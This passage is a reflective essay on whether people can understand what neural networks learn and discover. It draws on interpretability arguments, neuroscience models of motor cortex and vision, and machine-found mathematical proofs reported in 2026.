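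Even a gap in accuracy that nobody can close might not involve anything incomprehensible. Suppose physicists can classify 90% of jets correctly using four simple quantities, and a network classifies 93% correctly. The extra three percentage points could come from one concept that no human can grasp, or from 3,000 small corrections, each worth a thousandth of a point and easy to understand. In the second case, a physicist could learn any of the corrections but would probably never learn them all. Schwartz's evidence fits both possibilities. He also suggests that machines may have concepts more powerful than symmetry, which physicists value partly because it makes their theories easier to think about. He gives no example, and it is hard to see how he could if humans cannot grasp those concepts.

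### Alien concepts and explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the disagreement more precise by comparing the concepts a machine uses with those a person understands. The person can immediately understand any concept in both sets. People may be able to learn some of the machine's other concepts with effort or good teaching, as the grandmasters apparently did with AlphaZero's. The remaining concepts, which nobody can effectively translate into human terms, are alien concepts. They are an obstacle to explaining the machine only if its behaviour depends on them.

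Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term *principle of explanatory optimism* for the hope that such concepts are rare or unimportant. The strong form is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence within some class, and the weak form is that they can understand most of it. Both forms allow people plenty of time, concise explanations and aids to memory. If the principle is true, people can eventually learn whatever machines discover; otherwise, they may come to depend on knowledge that no human has.

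Ayonrinde and Jaburi present both forms as conjectures and say they offer no arguments that either is true. They do argue that research on the inner workings of networks can't succeed unless at least the weak form holds.

The principle is also incomplete, because nobody has defined the class of intelligences it applies to. If the class contained only systems that people can understand, the principle would be trivially true. If it contained every possible program, the strong form would cover programs too long for anyone to read in a lifetime. An interesting version would need a class somewhere between these two.

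The weak form also needs a way to measure "most". Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention the share of variance explained, but the experiments with the Jacobian lens suggest that an explanation could account for over 90% of the variance and still miss what mattered. It would be better to measure how often a person correctly predicts the model's behaviour, though someone who was right 99% of the time could still be wrong about the one case that did serious damage.

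Whether an explanation is good enough also depends on its purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that someone who wants to steer a model roughly needs less precision than someone who has to guarantee its safety. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* draws a comparison with fire. Chemists know what fire is and how to control it, but they may never be able to predict which fragment of a log will be the first ember to float away. A network might similarly be understandable in outline but far too complicated to follow in detail.

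That essay is optimistic about explaining intelligence in general, partly because claims that something must remain a mystery have a poor record. As late as 1903, the physicist Lord Kelvin believed biologists needed a "vital principle" beyond physical and chemical forces. This argument has some weight, but the record is biased towards optimists, since a single success can refute a claim of permanent mystery and nothing can confirm one. The essay is more cautious about particular systems. A language model may have no complete short description, because the machinery for one behaviour could occur in a thousand places. People might therefore discover how networks learn in general and still be unable to explain everything a particular network does.

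Proving that a concept is alien would be difficult, because somebody may later translate it. Pierucci and colleagues suggest looking for patterns of activity that recur reliably and affect a model's behaviour, but that no proposed meaning fits. Researchers could locate, measure and alter such a pattern without being able to say what it stood for.

Researchers might then understand more than they realised. Physicists say that electrons have "spin", though it isn't like the spin of any ordinary object, and students learn the concept mainly by learning the rules it follows. Similarly, if researchers knew when a pattern appeared in a network and what it did there, they could use it to predict the network's behaviour, which is most of what a human-intelligible explanation requires. A concept would be truly alien only if people couldn't learn it this way either, perhaps because its rules were too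 long.

### More distinctions than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues also give a version of their counting argument for networks with infinitely many possible states. They treat the state of a network as a list of numbers, one for the activity of each unit, and define a property as any set of states. "The model is representing Paris" is a property in this sense, but so is an arbitrary collection of states. People describe properties with finite strings of symbols, including words, equations and computer code. All such strings can go into a single numbered list, ordered by length and then alphabetically, so there are no more describable properties than there are whole numbers.

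If a network had infinitely many possible states, no numbered list could include all its properties. The proof comes from the nineteenth-century mathematician Georg Cantor. Given any such list, we can number an endless series of different states 1, 2, 3 and so on, then define a new property that includes each state only if the property with the same number excludes it. The new property differs from the first property on state 1, from the second on state 2, and so on, so it can't be on the list. Since all finite descriptions can be put in a numbered list, some properties have no finite description.

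The proof is valid but, as Pierucci and colleagues concede, it doesn't show that a trained network uses any of these properties. In fact, no trained network could use the properties that, by Cantor's argument, have no finite description. A trained network consists of a finite file of weights and a finite program that runs them. If it produces one word after some internal states and a different word after others, the file and the program together describe exactly which states are which. Pierucci and colleagues count computer code as description, so every distinction that a network computes has a finite description.

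Real networks also have only finitely many states, because computers store numbers with limited precision. Pierucci and colleagues recognise this and instead count descriptions of a given length, which is more informative. A network with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 128 billion bits. An essay of 10,000 words, chosen from a vocabulary of 50,000, contains at most about 156,000 bits. There are vastly more possible sets of weights than possible essays, so hardly any set can be specified exactly by such an essay.

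Nearly all of those possible networks, though, have random weights and would do nothing useful. Training picks out very unusual ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a network can memorise random data but can't learn to generalise from it. A network that performs well on new examples must have found some regularity, and regularities make shorter descriptions possible. Counting can't show how much shorter those descriptions would be, or whether a person could follow them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of compressing a computer file, which makes it shorter but no easier to understand.

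### Prediction and understanding in models of the brain

Neuroscientists already use networks that predict well but are hard to understand. In *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, Chirimuuta (2020) argues that neuroscientists face a trade-off between the two, and that models of what neurons compute have given them less understanding as the models have become more accurate.

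One of her examples is the motor cortex, a brain area that helps to control movement. Engineers are developing devices that let paralysed people move a cursor or robotic arm. The devices infer the intended movement from the firing of neurons. A method from 1986 assumes that each neuron has a preferred direction and adds these directions together, giving more weight to neurons that are firing faster. Suppose a neuron whose preferred direction is down fires 30 times a second, one whose preferred direction is left fires 10 times, and the rest are silent. The predicted movement is about 18° to the left of straight down. If the "left" neuron doubles its rate, the angle grows to about 34°. Anybody can tell without doing the calculation which way the prediction will shift, so the model meets de Regt and Dieks's criterion.

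The method also assumes that preferred directions are evenly spread and that firing follows a simple curve. Neither assumption is true, but the method worked surprisingly well, and researchers used methods of this kind for nearly three decades. David Sussillo and colleagues later trained a network to learn the relation between firing and movement directly from recordings. The network was faster and more accurate than the best simple method, but its builders couldn't say how the firing of particular neurons affected its predictions.

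Chirimuuta finds the same pattern in vision. Older, simpler models, which add up the light falling on different parts of a neuron's field of view, predict responses to dots and bars fairly well but fail with natural scenes. Networks do much better with natural scenes but are much harder to interpret. The older models were easy to understand because scientists knew their formulas and assumptions, could draw them as wiring diagrams, and could rely on the output rising roughly in proportion to the input. Chirimuuta thinks the networks predict better because they capture a relation between image and response that is too complicated to be understood this easily. She expects the trade-off between prediction and understanding to persist even if researchers learn to extract a network's formula, because the formula would have too many terms for anyone to see what changing one of them would do.

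In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner accept that accurate models may be harder to understand, but deny that neuroscientists must therefore understand the brain less. Scientists want to understand the brain, and a model is only a means to that end. In their example, some behaviour depends on five factors. Bob's model adds up two of them, which he can do perfectly in his head. Alice's model uses all five with different weights, but when she applies it, she sometimes makes mistakes and always leaves out the fifth factor.

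For example, suppose the factors are 10, 10, 30, 10 and 10, and the weights are 0.8, 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The true answer is 41. Bob predicts 20, while Alice predicts 40 if she gets the arithmetic right. Alice understands her model less well than Bob understands his, but she knows more about the behaviour.

The example shows that people can learn more from a model even when it is harder to understand. But Alice deals with only five factors, whereas a network might have millions. Crook and Kästner also stipulate that each number in her model corresponds to something real, which may not be true of an accurate network.

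The Transmitter describes a neural network that Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained on tens of millions of simulated planetary orbits. It learned to predict the planets' positions very accurately. But when they trained it further to calculate the force of gravity, the forces made no sense, and the law they implied changed with the part of the data the researchers examined. The network had apparently learned a patchwork of rules that worked for the orbits it had seen. It is much harder to explain than the orbits themselves, which follow one simple law known since Newton, and studying the network would not have revealed that law.

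*Digging deeper with deep learning?* describes the common view that a model can help people understand something only if they understand the model, and notes that the philosopher Emily Sullivan challenged this view in 2022. She argued that the main obstacle to understanding is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it represents. The experiment with orbits supports her emphasis on that connection, because the researchers could test it without first working out what every part of the network did.

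A 2022 study of short-term memory by Leo Kozachkov and colleagues is better evidence for Crook and Kästner's view than the Alice and Bob example. The researchers trained some networks with connections that briefly changed strength after use, and others without. Both kinds could remember an item despite distractions, but the networks with changing connections coped better with damage, and their activity was more like that of the prefrontal cortex, a brain area involved in memory. The researchers learned something about how the brain may work without explaining any individual weight, because they had chosen how the networks would differ.

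Chirimuuta is probably right about individual models, and Crook and Kästner are probably right that neuroscience as a whole can still gain understanding from them. But the four-premise argument is about whether people can understand the networks themselves. The two sides disagree about this less than you would expect from their titles, because Crook and Kästner concede that the more accurate models may well be harder to understand.

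### The machine-found proofs of 2026

Mathematics is a good place to test whether people can understand what machines discover, because mathematicians can be certain that a proof is correct without understanding it. If the proof is in a language such as Lean, a computer can check every step.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, and it was 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. A 76,000-line version appeared on 25 November, and Michael Rubinstein reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that computer checks had confirmed both versions.

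A person reading for eight hours every day, at ten seconds a line, would need about 16 years for the first version and 26 days for the second. The form in which a machine first delivers a result can therefore be a very poor guide to whether people could follow it. Length isn't the only difficulty, because a person could check all 76,000 lines without seeing why the hypothesis is true. On the other hand, Lean requires many small steps that mathematicians would skip, so an explanation written for people might be far shorter. The computer checks establish that the proof is correct, but they don't show whether anyone has grasped its main ideas.

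Mathematicians have accepted this kind of certainty before. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. People could follow the overall strategy, but a computer had to check nearly 2,000 cases. Twenty years later, other mathematicians reduced the number to 633, which was still too many to check comfortably by hand. The difficulty for people is the number of cases, and nobody thinks that any of them involves an alien concept.

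There is more direct evidence that people understood a machine's proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture concerns yes-or-no questions about a large input, and implies that on most random inputs a quantum computer can't answer them with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. A system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an Anthropic model, found the proof in early November on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

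In October, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which overturned two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. An Anthropic model had produced the proof, which they then simplified and strengthened. The time needed for one of the problems was thought to grow as the square of the input's size, but the new exponent is 1.9992. With a million numbers, that would save about 1%, so the result matters mainly for understanding which problems are hard. Alman and Vassilevska Williams must have understood a good deal of the machine's argument to improve it. Their improvement of the proof comes close to meeting de Regt and Dieks's criterion, and is better evidence of understanding than a statement that the proof made sense to them.

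The ideas in such proofs can be new to mathematicians without being alien. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, a version of ChatGPT proved an old conjecture using a method no human had thought of, which experts believe may have further uses. Liam Price, who gave ChatGPT the problem, was 23 and had no advanced training in mathematics.

Together these cases are good evidence that people can understand at least some important discoveries that machines make first. They are less useful for estimating what share people can understand, because experts are most likely to report on the proofs they could follow. Unlike a network trained on particle collisions, language models have also learned from a huge amount of mathematics that people wrote, so their proofs probably use mostly human concepts.

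The proofs also don't help much with explaining the systems that found them. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), Terence Tao discussed an AI-found example that disproved another old conjecture. Mathematicians can verify it extremely quickly, but Tao thought that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. Knowing that the example works, or even why, doesn't explain how the model came up with it.

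Many mathematicians worry that understanding is falling behind. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Tao and 24 other Fields medallists accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that this is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. The public list of submissions to the 2027 meeting of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, showed 1,665 papers, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years. The organisers say that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. They now require a video of an author explaining each paper, but an author could make a very good one without knowing how the model found the proof.
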